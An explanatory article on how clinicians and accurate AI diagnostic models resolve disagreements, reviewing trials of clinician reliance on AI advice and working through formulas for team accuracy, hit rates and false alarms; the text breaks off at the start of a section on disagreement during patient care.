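# How clinicians and accurate AI models resolve disagreements in medical decisions

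## When a clinician and an accurate model disagree

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or advice about a diagnosis, a risk or a treatment. Sometimes the advice contradicts what the clinician already thinks. In the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, a patient with a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that has travelled to the lungs, improved and then got worse. The medical team suspected that the clot medication was failing. A language model from OpenAI, working from the patient's medical record, pointed instead to a history of lupus, an autoimmune disease whose inflammation could explain the decline. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports that the model was right. It places the inflammation in the heart, while Medical Brief places it in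 the lungs, but both accounts say the model's diagnosis was better.

The model's answer did not affect this patient's care, because researchers ran the model on the patient's record afterwards. If the physicians had seen the answer in time, they would have faced two explanations that call for different treatment, with no proof yet of either. The model's good average accuracy would have been a reason to take lupus seriously, but the physicians could not have known from it whether the model was right in this case.

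### How anyone knows who was right

To score a diagnosis, researchers need a reference standard, which is later or independent evidence, such as a biopsy, that shows who was right. The lupus case comes from *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), first released as a preprint. For 79 emergency patients, two physicians read the entire medical record, including follow-up visits, and wrote down the final diagnosis. OpenAI's o1 model and two other experienced physicians then saw only what the record contained at three earlier points, and each listed up to five possible diagnoses.

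At triage, when a nurse first assesses the patient, the model's list contained the right diagnosis or a very close one in 65.8% of cases, compared with 54.4% and 48.1% for the two physicians. By admission to a ward or intensive care, the gap had narrowed, with the model at 79.7% and the physicians at 75.9% and 68.4%. Harvard Magazine's *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows* reports that the version published in *Science* in 2026 covers 76 emergency cases. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) gives that version's headline figures as 67% for the model and 55% for physicians.

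The model scored well, and the graders did not know which lists came from a machine. But an answer counted as right if the diagnosis appeared anywhere on a list of five, and at triage the model still missed it about a third of the time. The reference diagnosis was also less certain than a biopsy result, because two physicians inferred it from what the treating teams had tested for and written down. They too could have missed a disease that nobody looked for.

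For yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has a disease, researchers report two measures of accuracy because a single figure doesn't separate missed cases from false alarms. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the model doesn't flag. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease and a model has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It flags 90 of the 100 sick patients and 90 of the 900 healthy ones. The model is right for 90% of patients, but half of its flags are false alarms, so a clinician who doubts a flag has a decent chance of being right. A clinician who doubts an all-clear is almost always wrong, because only 10 of the model's 820 all-clears are mistaken.

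### The four possible outcomes

In most hospitals that use such software, the model makes a recommendation and one clinician accepts or rejects it. This arrangement is called AI as advisor. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on healthcare quality, says it shifts the clinician's role from making decisions to reviewing the model's recommendations, with the clinician as the final check. AHRQ also warns that the arrangement assumes people review machine output well and consistently, which they often do not.

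It is easier to see where the review can go wrong if the clinician records an initial judgment before seeing the model's output. Each case then falls into one of four groups, depending on whether only the clinician, only the model, both or neither agreed with the reference standard. The table uses invented patient numbers for a model that is right 80% of the time and a clinician who is right 70% of the time.

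| Outcome | Patients out of 100 | Clinician keeps the initial judgment | Clinician accepts the model's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | Right | Right |
| Only the model right | 20 | Wrong (underreliance) | Right |
| Only the clinician right | 10 | Right | Wrong (overreliance) |
| Both wrong | 10 | Wrong | Wrong |

Underreliance is rejecting the model's advice when it is correct. Overreliance is accepting the advice when it is wrong, and it is called automation bias when it comes from trusting automation by default. Both errors cause harm in the middle rows, where only one party is right and the result depends on which one is followed. These are disagreement cases, in which the clinician's initial judgment differs from the model's output. Some cases in the last row can also be disagreements, because on an open question such as "what is wrong with this patient?", the clinician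 and the model can name different wrong diseases, and choosing either one does not help. If both name the same wrong disease, there is no disagreement to prompt a second look.

*Recent Advances, Applications and Open Challenges in Machine Learning for Health* (2025), a report on expert roundtables, describes a 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues as finding that clinicians disregarded 20% of a model's predictions even when every prediction was correct. The exact number deserves some caution because it comes from a secondhand remark in a discussion. Participants attributed this underreliance to clinicians' preference for judgment developed over years of training and practice.

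*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a case of overreliance from a trial in Lahore, Pakistan. A 55-year-old woman had drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and weakness that grew through the day. Her blood held antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease in which nerve signals fail to reach the muscles properly. The AI instead diagnosed amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement, and cited an electrical muscle test that the physicians had never received. The researchers, Ihsan Qazi and his colleagues, had planted the error. Physicians who could consult advice with errors in three of six cases averaged 73.3% on a diagnostic reasoning score, compared with 84.9% for those whose advice was accurate throughout. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered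 how to evaluate its answers.

The size of the two middle rows in real practice is hard to determine from the accuracies that Brodeur and colleagues report for each party. The difference between two accuracies equals the share of cases that only the model got right minus the share that only the physician got right. At triage, that difference was 11.4 percentage points for the first physician. The same two accuracies would fit a physician who was never right alone or one who was right alone in 34% of cases. A hospital that always followed the model would lose nothing in the first scenario, but in the second it would lose the physician's correct answers in that 34% of cases.

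### The trial that made the problem widely known

Most of the attention to this subject goes back to one randomized trial from late 2023, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). The participants were 50 US-licensed physicians, 26 of them attendings and 24 residents still in training. A random half got access to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, through ChatGPT Plus. Everyone could use their usual resources, such as Google or the medical reference UpToDate. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The cases came from real patients and had never been made public, so GPT-4 could not have memorized the answers in training.

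For each case, the physician filled in a grid with three candidate diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders who did not know the physician's group gave points for every part. A score is therefore the percentage of rubric points a physician earned, though readers can easily mistake it for the percentage of patients diagnosed correctly.

| Group | Median score per case | Middle half of scores |
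|---|---|---|
| Physicians with GPT-4 and usual resources | 76% | 66–87% |
| Physicians with usual resources only | 74% | 63–84% |
| GPT-4 alone, three runs | 92% | 82–97% |

Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 2 percentage points higher than those without it after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), a result compatible with a modest benefit or slight harm. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it (95% confidence interval 2 to 30). Ethan Goh told Stanford's institute for human-centered AI that the lack of improvement surprised the team.

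The comparison with the model alone is less reliable than the headline result suggests. It was a secondary analysis of six cases, and the researchers had refined GPT-4's prompt, while the physicians got no training in prompting. Brodeur and colleagues later gave the same six cases to o1-preview, a newer OpenAI model, which scored a median of 97%. The interval for its lead over the physicians using GPT-4 still ran from −2 to 39 points, because six cases are too few to measure even a gap that large with precision.

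The trial's data also cannot show whether physicians saw the right answer and rejected it. Nobody recorded the physicians' initial judgments before they used GPT-4, so the number of disagreements is unknown. Nor do the scores distinguish physicians who rejected good advice from those who got poor advice because they asked a poor question. Goh and colleagues discuss prompting and interface design as possible explanations for the result. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, adds that physicians may have stuck to their first list of diagnoses or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it, but notes that the trial tested none of these explanations.

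Later trials with other tasks and workflows did find gains. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians answered questions about what to do next for a patient, and those with GPT-4 scored higher. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review, reports a gain of 6.5 points (interval 2.7 to 10.2) and about two extra minutes per case. Brodeur and colleagues, who reused the five cases, list medians of 34% for physicians without GPT-4, 41% for physicians with it and 42% for GPT-4 alone. In this task, then, physicians with GPT-4 roughly matched the model, which scored only somewhat higher than physicians without it. Another trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, started from Goh's result and gave clinicians a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate on the diagnosis. Goh's trial still matters, but it shows less than its reputation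 suggests. Physicians who were given a strong model and left to decide how to use it did not reliably improve.

### Why a better model has to contradict

*The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions* (Marwaha, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that an algorithm can outperform a physician only by sometimes conflicting with the physician's judgment. But physicians, it argues, do not know how to use information that conflicts with what they already believe, even when it would lead them to the right answer. The model therefore outperforms physicians in the same cases where they handle its advice worst.

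The first half of the paradox follows from the table of outcomes. Let $p$ be the fraction of the 20 "only the model right" cases in which the clinician accepts the advice, and $q$ the fraction of the 10 "only the clinician right" cases in which the clinician does the same. The team then gets

$$20p - 10q$$

more patients right than the clinician would alone. The other 70 patients drop out of the sum entirely. A clinician who always accepts gains 10 patients and merely matches the model. One who accepts half the time, without any sense of which advice is good, gains 5. Only a clinician who can tell the 20 from the 10 gets close to the full 20, for a team that is right about 90 patients in 100. (Agreement may still save time or reassure a clinician, but it does not correct a diagnosis.)

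The second half is a claim about people, and Goh's trial supports it less than it seems to, for the reasons above. Physicians do sometimes act when a model contradicts them. In *AI will beat your doctor but a NYTimes story and NatMed paper*, Prasad discusses a 45-year-old smoker with shortness of breath. A model's reading of his electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, led to an ultrasound scan that revealed a weakly pumping heart. Prasad complains that the tracing was plainly abnormal and any competent doctor should have ordered the scan anyway. If he is right, we learn more from the case about the first doctor than about the model. A quick test could also settle this disagreement, which is not true of many others.

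Marwaha and colleagues conclude that an algorithm must make accurate recommendations and also change physicians' minds when they are wrong. They suggest structured protocols for the interaction. But a system that is simply more persuasive would raise both $p$ and $q$, which would help the patients with lupus but harm those with myasthenia gravis.

### What a team has to settle

Someone has to notice a disagreement before it can be resolved. Adam Rodman, a senior author of the emergency study, described two possible uses of AI to Harvard Magazine. One is a system that checks the health record in the background for missed diagnoses, and the other is a second opinion for the physician. The background system has to interrupt a clinician who may be confident and busy. The second opinion reaches only clinicians who ask for it, and those most sure of a wrong diagnosis have the least reason to ask.

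When a clinician and an accurate model disagree, someone has to weigh the two opinions. If the AI is an advisor, the same clinician does this, and is hardly neutral after being contradicted. A colleague could decide instead, or the hospital could set a rule in advance.

The team also has less evidence to weigh than a study might suggest, because the reference standard usually becomes available only later. When the team decides, it has the patient's record, any support the model offers, the model's past performance on similar patients and perhaps one more test. The clinician can also see and examine the patient, while the model in the emergency study worked from text alone. Checking where a claim came from can matter a good deal. In the Lahore case, the advice rested on a test result that was not in the physicians' file.

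Many people's instinct is to leave the final decision to the physician. In *German medical students´ views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine*, 82.5% of 833 students agreed that the physician's judgment should prevail over a well-tested and accurate algorithm when the two conflict about treatment, and 8.4% agreed that the algorithm's should. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* also keeps the clinician in charge, as the person with a duty to act in the patient's interest. That position bears on who is legally responsible for a wrong decision. But the paper argues that more information alone may not resolve the conflict, and that clinicians need a structured procedure for doing so.

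## Why an accurate model does not guarantee an accurate team

A team whose model is right 90% of the time can still be wrong almost twice as often as the model, because the physician can reject correct advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for a team's accuracy when the AI acts as advisor and applies it to data from ten earlier experiments.

### The advice-taking formula

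The formula covers decisions with two possible answers, such as whether a skin lesion is malignant. Let $p_H$ and $p_{AI}$ be the shares of cases that the clinician and the model each get right working alone. The share of correct opposing advice that the clinician accepts, $p$ earlier, is usually called the hit rate (HR). The share of incorrect opposing advice that the clinician accepts, $q$ earlier, is usually called the false alarm rate (FAR).

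Berger and colleagues assume that clinicians never change their minds when the model agrees with them. They also assume independent errors, meaning that a clinician's mistake on a patient makes the model no more or less likely to be wrong about the same patient. The team's accuracy is then

$$p_H\,p_{AI} \;+\; p_H(1-p_{AI})(1-\text{FAR}) \;+\; (1-p_H)\,p_{AI}\,\text{HR}$$

The three terms stand for cases where the clinician and the model are both right, cases where only the clinician is right and keeps the initial judgment, and cases where only the model is right and the clinician accepts its advice.

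Suppose a clinician is right 75% of the time and a model is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, then out of 1,000 patients, both are right for about 675, only the model is right for about 225, only the clinician is right for about 75, and both are wrong for about 25. If the clinician accepts 34% of correct opposing advice and 20% of incorrect opposing advice, the team gets the right answer for the 675 patients where both were right, about 77 of the 225 where only the model was right, and 60 of the 75 where only the clinician was right. The team's accuracy is therefore about 81%.

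That is 6 points better than the clinician alone and 9 points worse than the model alone. The clinician correctly resisted the model for 60 patients but rejected correct advice for about 148 others. With the same false alarm rate, the hit rate would have to exceed about 73% for the team to beat the model. This threshold is high because the model is right in 75% of the disagreements (225 of 300). For the team to beat the model, the clinician has to reject wrong advice at more than three times the rate at which they reject correct advice.

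### Discrimination and response bias

A clinician could raise the hit rate by accepting more advice of every kind, good and bad, or by getting better at recognizing which advice is correct. Berger and colleagues separate these two possibilities with signal detection theory, a method that psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise. Discrimination is the clinician's ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice, and response bias is the general tendency to accept or reject advice whatever its quality. In symbols,

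$$d' = z(\text{HR}) - z(\text{FAR}), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(\text{HR}) + z(\text{FAR})\right]$$

where $z$ converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A clinician who accepts correct and incorrect advice equally often has a $d'$ of zero. A positive $c$ means a leaning towards rejection, and a negative $c$ a leaning towards acceptance. The clinician in the example has a $d'$ of about 0.43 and a $c$ of about 0.63, which is weak discrimination combined with a marked reluctance to take advice.

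The table keeps the same clinician and model and changes only how the clinician responds to opposing advice.

| Response to opposing advice | HR | FAR | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects all of it | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| Weak discrimination, leans towards rejection | 34% | 20% | 81% |
| Same discrimination, no leaning | 58% | 42% | 85% |
| Accepts all of it | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Much better discrimination ($d'$ about 1.5) | 73% | 20% | 90% |
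| Perfect discrimination | 100% | 0% | 97.5% |

When discrimination is as weak as in the example, the clinician does best by accepting nearly all of the model's advice, and so adds almost nothing to the model. The team needs discrimination here to achieve complementarity, which means doing better than either member alone.

How much people would gain by accepting more of a model's advice depends on the task. When people tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, they were right 51% of the time and the model 87%, so they could have gained a lot simply by accepting more advice. When they judged whether book reviews were positive or negative, they were right 88% of the time and the model 84%. They already had almost no overall tendency to accept or reject advice in that task, and accepting more would not have helped them much.

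### What people did with opposing advice

The 34% and 20% in the example come from ten experimental datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, which contain more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. Four of the datasets are medical. Dermatologists assessed images of skin lesions in two of them, expert endoscopists classified lesions in colonoscopy videos in the third, and less experienced endoscopists did so in the fourth. In the other six, laypeople judged consumer reviews, news headlines, possible deepfake videos and the chance that an offender would be rearrested.

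People and models disagreed in about a third of cases. In those disagreements, people adopted the model's answer 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when the model was wrong. Per 100 cases, people rejected about 14 pieces of correct advice and accepted about 3 pieces of wrong advice. These teams showed some overreliance of the kind seen in Lahore, but underreliance caused far more errors.

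Berger and colleagues also sorted participants by how well they did without advice. The weakest third had the most to gain from a good model, but their discrimination and response bias did not differ systematically from those of the strongest third. So people do not seem to adjust their use of advice to how much they need it.

A hospital cannot assume that the 34% figure applies to its own staff. In four of the non-medical datasets, different people worked with and without advice, so Berger and colleagues had to infer acceptance from the difference between the groups. They set the acceptance rate to zero where everyone in the unaided group already agreed with the model, which may lower the pooled figures. The medical datasets contain the same doctor's answers before and after advice, but the two rounds of colonoscopy videos were at least two weeks apart, and a doctor may have changed an answer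 just from looking again. The medical models also analyzed images or video and were about 80% accurate, so the figures are at best indirect evidence of how physicians respond to a language model's arguments for a diagnosis.

In 37 of 41 comparisons, the formula correctly predicted whether using AI as an advisor would do better or worse than having a second person settle disagreements.

### When both make the same mistakes

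A clinician's errors and a model's errors are often not independent, though it is convenient to assume they are. A blurred image or an unusual form of a disease can mislead both. If they tend to err on the same patients, they disagree less often, and the clinician has fewer chances to catch the model's mistakes.

The next table again uses a clinician who is right 75% of the time and a model that is right 90% of the time, with a hit rate of 34% and a false alarm rate of 20%. Only the share of patients for whom both are wrong varies.

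| | No shared errors | Independent errors | Many shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 0% | 2.5% | 8% |
| Only the model right | 25% | 22.5% | 17% |
| Only the clinician right | 10% | 7.5% | 2% |
| Model right when they disagree | 71% | 75% | 89% |
| Team accuracy | 81.5% | 81% | 80% |
| Hit rate needed to match the model | 68% | 73% | 91% |
| Team accuracy with perfect discrimination | 100% | 97.5% | 92% |

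Team accuracy barely changes, but the best accuracy the team could achieve falls from 100% to 92%. In the right-hand column, even a clinician who always knew when to follow the model's advice could improve on the model by only 2 points. A hospital that wants complementarity should therefore consider which patients a model gets wrong as well as how many. Clinicians may have more to contribute if they work with a slightly less accurate model that errs on different patients than they do.

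The pooled data suggest that people and models tend to make errors on the same cases. The models were wrong in 23% of cases, and a person correctly disagreed in 13% of all cases, which leaves about 10% in which both were wrong. If errors were independent, the same accuracies would give about 7%. Some of this overlap could come from mixing easy datasets with hard ones. But the cases that models got wrong were also harder for people. Among disagreements, a second person judging without advice was right in 47% of the cases the model got wrong, compared with 71% of those it got right.

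### Why the average misleads in a disagreement

A model's published accuracy describes all the patients in a test. Disagreements are a selected group of patients, and the selection depends on the clinician. With independent errors, the chance that the model is right, given a disagreement, is

$$\frac{(1-p_H)\,p_{AI}}{(1-p_H)\,p_{AI} + p_H(1-p_{AI})}$$

By this calculation, a model that is right 90% of the time has a 75% chance of being right when it contradicts a clinician who is right 75% of the time. The chance falls to 50% if the clinician is also right 90% of the time, and to 32% if the clinician is right 95% of the time. A trainee and a senior specialist can therefore have good reason to respond differently to the same advice on the same patient. The drop was smaller in the pooled experiments, where models were right in 77% of all cases but only about 62% of disagreements.

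A model's average accuracy can also hide differences between groups of patients. The model may do very well on most people and poorly on the elderly, or on those with two diseases at once. If clinicians disagree with it mostly in the groups where it is weak, its overall accuracy is a poor guide to who is right.

A model's flags can also become less reliable when it moves to a hospital where the disease is rarer. Half of the flags from the earlier model, with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, were correct when 100 of 1,000 patients had the disease. At a hospital where only 20 of 1,000 have it, the model correctly flags 18 sick patients and wrongly flags 98 healthy ones. It is still right for 90% of patients, but about 84% of its flags are now false alarms. A clinician who learned at the old hospital to take every flag seriously would rely too heavily on the model at the new one.

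This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the model's sensitivity and specificity stay the same in a new setting. Different scanners, record-keeping habits or patients could lower them too. If the model's accuracy fell from 90% to 80%, it would be right in 57% of its disagreements with the 75%-accurate clinician, down from 75%. A hospital can check for such a drop by comparing the model with a reference standard on its own patients, preferably with separate results for the cases where the model and clinician disagree.

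### Results from other human-AI teams

The gap between team and model also appears outside medicine. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had to report how well people did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

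The experiments measured different things, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted the results to Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. A negative value means the team did worse than what it was compared with.

| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of people and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
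| The same, where the AI alone was stronger | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, where people alone were stronger | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

People performed better on average with AI than without it, but the teams performed worse than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone. The gap was largest when the AI was the better one, as it is when a clinician works with a more accurate model.

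Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging advice about it. They cite an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. On fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the team 69%. On bird photographs, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the team 90%. If people's errors were independent of the AI's, they could reach that 90% by accepting about 80% of the correct advice that contradicted their own answer and only 10% of the incorrect advice. That would mean they told correct advice from incorrect far better than people did in Berger and colleagues' pooled data. The bird result fits the suspicion well, but two tasks are not enough to establish it.

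The averages combine experiments with very different results, and the participants ranged from doctors to students and online workers. A g of −0.54 cannot be converted into a number of missed diagnoses. Still, the result makes it hard to assume that a good model and a competent person will produce a better team by default.

In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) offer a more hopeful re-analysis of the same 74 studies. They point out that the typical participant had one session, no practice and about 30 cases, and never learned which answers were correct. Participants were told the right answer after each case in only 10 studies. In conditions with this feedback, g against the better member was 0.12, compared with −0.17 without it. The estimated difference was 0.34, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.69, and no study randomly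 assigned participants to receive feedback. These results are a good reason to run such an experiment, but weak evidence that feedback would bring teams up to the level of their better member.

Clinicians may see the outcomes of only some of their disagreements with a model, so they could easily draw the wrong lesson about when to trust it. For example, a dermatologist who removes a suspicious mole gets a biopsy result, but one who leaves a mole alone may never learn whether that was a mistake.

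Newer AI has not removed the shortfall either. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the 2024 analysis for generative AI with 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier set. Teams again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people and AI (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for papers, selected them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. It is reassuring that the result agrees with the 2024 one, but a more thorough check could change the exact figure.

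### Why the most accurate model may not be the best teammate

A model's accuracy on certain patients does not help the team if clinicians ignore its advice on those patients. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) applies this point to a hypothetical user who accepts a recommendation when the model is confident enough and otherwise solves the case alone, which takes time and effort. The paper argues that developers should focus on making the confident recommendations to such a user more numerous and more reliable, even if the model gets worse on the other cases.

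Suppose model A is confident about 60 of 100 patients and right about 57 of them, and is right about 32 of the other 40. Model B is confident about 80 patients and right about 78 of them, but right about only 10 of the other 20. Model A is more accurate overall, at 89% against 88%. Each model is paired with a clinician who accepts every confident recommendation and decides the remaining cases alone, with 75% accuracy. The team with model A gets 87 patients right, and the team with model B gets 93.

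Bansal and colleagues tried to train models like B, using a score that adds points for correct decisions and subtracts points for mistakes and for the user's effort. On a dataset for predicting deaths in hospital, their method lowered accuracy by 0.4 percentage points and raised the team's expected score, which they calculated from the model's stated probabilities. But the team's score on its actual decisions fell from 0.80 to 0.765. The same mismatch appeared on most of the other datasets. The users were simulated, perfectly rational and, in the main tests, never wrong when they solved a case themselves. The argument against choosing a model on accuracy alone is sound, but these experiments do not provide a dependable way to train a better one.

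An update that makes a model more accurate can still make the team perform worse. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who uses a model to predict which patients will return to hospital after discharge. The model is 95% accurate, and over a year she learns that she can trust it for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate overall but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor still trusts the model for these patients, so she may accept its wrong predictions.

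To test this effect, Bansal and colleagues had online workers play a game in which they inspected 150 objects for defects with an AI assistant. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents, and working out the answer independently earned nothing. The assistant was right 80% of the time, so accepting everything earned nothing on average, and workers could profit only by learning which kinds of object it got wrong. Halfway through, some workers received an update that raised the assistant's accuracy to 85% but introduced errors on new kinds of object. They did worse than workers whose assistant never changed. An equally accurate update that introduced no new errors improved performance.

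Ordinary training does not prevent such disruption. Bansal and colleagues measure an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right. For one type of model predicting deaths in hospital, they compared a version trained on 200 examples with one trained on 5,000. The chance that the model ranked a patient who died as higher-risk than one who survived rose from 68% to 77%, but compatibility was only 40%. This is probably an extreme case, since few hospitals would start with a model trained on 200 patients. Developers can reduce the problem by penalizing errors during training that the old model did not make. In the tests, a moderate penalty made updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but aiming for high compatibility could make the new model noticeably less accurate.

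## How clinicians respond when a model contradicts them

When a model contradicts a clinician, the clinician can recheck the case, doubt the model or doubt their own first reading. They then keep their initial judgment, switch to the model's answer or choose a third answer. An acceptance rate measures only the final answer, and two clinicians can reach the same answer in very different ways.

### Rechecking, doubting and deciding

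Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, observed radiologists in three departments that used AI tools at a major US hospital. One department diagnosed breast cancer, another lung cancer, and the third assessed bone age, a measure of how mature a child's skeleton is. The tools' results often differed from the radiologist's first judgment and came without even the partial explanation that a disagreeing colleague could have given. In all three departments, this left the radiologists less certain than before.

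Only the lung cancer radiologists consistently worked the AI's results into their final diagnoses. They used what Lebovitz and colleagues call AI interrogation practices, working out how the AI's claim related to their own knowledge. This took a lot of effort from already overworked radiologists. In the other two departments, radiologists regularly ignored the AI's result or accepted it without much reflection. Ignoring results tends to cause underreliance and accepting them unreflectively tends to cause overreliance, but in both cases the radiologist hasn't compared the AI's claim with their own knowledge.

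In experiments reported in *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions*, Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues (2020) gave 68 novice and 12 experienced physicians AI advice that was sometimes wrong. Both groups made more diagnostic errors with wrong advice than with no advice. Jussupow and colleagues trace many of the errors to poor self-monitoring (keeping track of one's own reasoning) and poor system monitoring (judging whether the system's advice is believable in the case at hand). Physicians who question only the system may dismiss good advice because of a general belief about AI, while those who question only themselves may adopt a wrong answer without looking at the image again.

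The University of Mannheim's *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions with AI* describes a 2019 talk about an experiment by the same team, in which the researchers deliberately made half of the system's recommendations wrong. This gave them many errors to study, but a physician should respond differently to a tool that is right nine times out of ten than to one that is right half the time.

Clinicians can also gather more evidence, an option most experiments leave out. In *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems*, Mahdavi, White and colleagues (2026) asked 61 UK consultant cardiologists what they would do if an AI tool contradicted them about coronary artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the heart. The most common answer was to order further tests. Many said they would ask a colleague or review the patient's other results and records. A smaller number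 would repeat the test or re-examine the same information, and only a few would do nothing.

The cardiologists also stated how confident they would have to be in their own diagnosis to take no further action. The average was 69% when they had found disease and the AI had not, and 65% when the AI had found disease and they had not. Those who trusted AI more required greater confidence when only they had found disease, while years of experience made no clear difference in either case. The questions were hypothetical, and a cardiologist with a full clinic may do less than they described.

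A bar of 65% is lower than it sounds, because the contradiction itself should reduce the cardiologist's confidence. Suppose a cardiologist is 65% sure and is right that often when they feel this way. A model that is right for 80% of patients, whether or not they have the disease, then gives the opposite answer. If their errors are independent, the chance that the cardiologist is right falls to

$$\frac{0.65 \times 0.20}{0.65 \times 0.20 + 0.35 \times 0.80} \approx 32\%$$

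Doing nothing at that point would mean keeping a diagnosis that is probably wrong.

Interviews suggest why clinicians often doubt the model before they doubt themselves. *Patients', clinicians' and developers' perspectives and experiences of artificial intelligence* (Baillie, Stewart-Lord and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 16 clinicians at two English hospitals that had tried an AI product for heart scans. One clinician explained that the software was new, so colleagues questioned its accuracy before their own. Clinicians also remembered patients the AI had rated low risk who turned out to have serious coronary disease, including one who later had bypass surgery. Nobody could recall the AI finding disease that a clinician had missed.

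These experiences gave clinicians a reason to distrust the AI, but they saw only some of the outcomes. They treated patients according to their own reading, so a patient whom only the AI suspected of disease might go home without another test, and the clinician might never learn whether the AI was right.

### What happened in 499 disagreements

Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, studied disagreements between an AI model and 13 clinicians: three otology professors (senior ear specialists), five senior residents and five junior residents. Each clinician looked at the same 100 endoscope photographs of eardrums and decided whether each eardrum had a hole, fluid behind it, or neither. Three months later they saw the photographs again in a different order, this time with the AI's answer but no confidence score or explanation.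 The AI diagnosed 95 of the 100 images correctly.

The clinicians' initial judgments differed from the AI's answer in 499 of 1,300 assessments. In 395 of these (79.2%), they switched to the AI's answer at the second reading, and 95.9% of those final diagnoses were correct. In the other 104, they either kept their first diagnosis (90) or chose a third diagnosis (14), and only 31.7% of those final diagnoses were correct.

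| | Professors | Senior residents | Junior residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first reading | 78.7% | 65.0% | 54.4% |
| Disagreements with the AI | 76 of 300 | 187 of 500 | 236 of 500 |
| Accepted the AI's answer | 65.8% | 84.0% | 79.7% |
| Right after accepting | 96.0% | 96.8% | 95.2% |
| Right after rejecting | 42.3% | 46.7% | 16.7% |
| Right at second reading | 89.7% | 93.8% | 86.6% |

The 31.7% understates how well clinicians chose which advice to reject. The AI erred on only five images, so it was wrong in 10–13% of the disagreements. Clinicians who rejected its advice at random would have been right at most 13% of the time, so they had some ability to spot its errors. The published counts imply that they accepted about 84–87% of correct opposing advice and 25–33% of wrong opposing advice, which gives a $d'$ of roughly 1.5 to 1.8, far above the 0.43 implied by the pooled experiments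 in the previous section. Rejecting advice still lowered their overall accuracy because so little of it was wrong.

Seniority affected both kinds of error. By the same calculation, the professors accepted only about one in seven pieces of wrong advice, while the junior residents accepted between a third and a half. But the professors accepted only about three-quarters of the correct advice, while the senior residents accepted more than 90%. The professors began almost 14 points ahead of the senior residents and finished 4 points behind them. These differences between groups are rough estimates because there were only three professors and five images on which the AI was wrong.

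The three-month gap also makes it hard to know how many changes the AI caused. Between readings, 46 correct diagnoses became wrong, and in 33 of these cases the AI had agreed with the original diagnosis. Yi and colleagues attribute those 33 changes to ordinary variation when someone reads the same image twice. Some of the changes that looked like acceptance of the AI's advice probably have the same cause. No group reread the images without AI, so there is no way to separate the AI's effect from this variation or from the effect of three more months of practice.

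Yi and colleagues also suggest that the AI may have led professors to see fluid that was not there. But the professors followed wrong advice only twice, so such errors can explain few of the 15 correct diagnoses they lost.

The reference standard gave the AI an advantage too. The same two otologists labeled the images used to train the AI and the images used to test it, so the AI had learned from the people whose opinion counted as correct. Some of the professors' mistakes may have been differences of opinion with these two experts. The researchers also dropped every image on which the two disagreed, which kept the hardest images out of the test.

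### Disagreement during patient care

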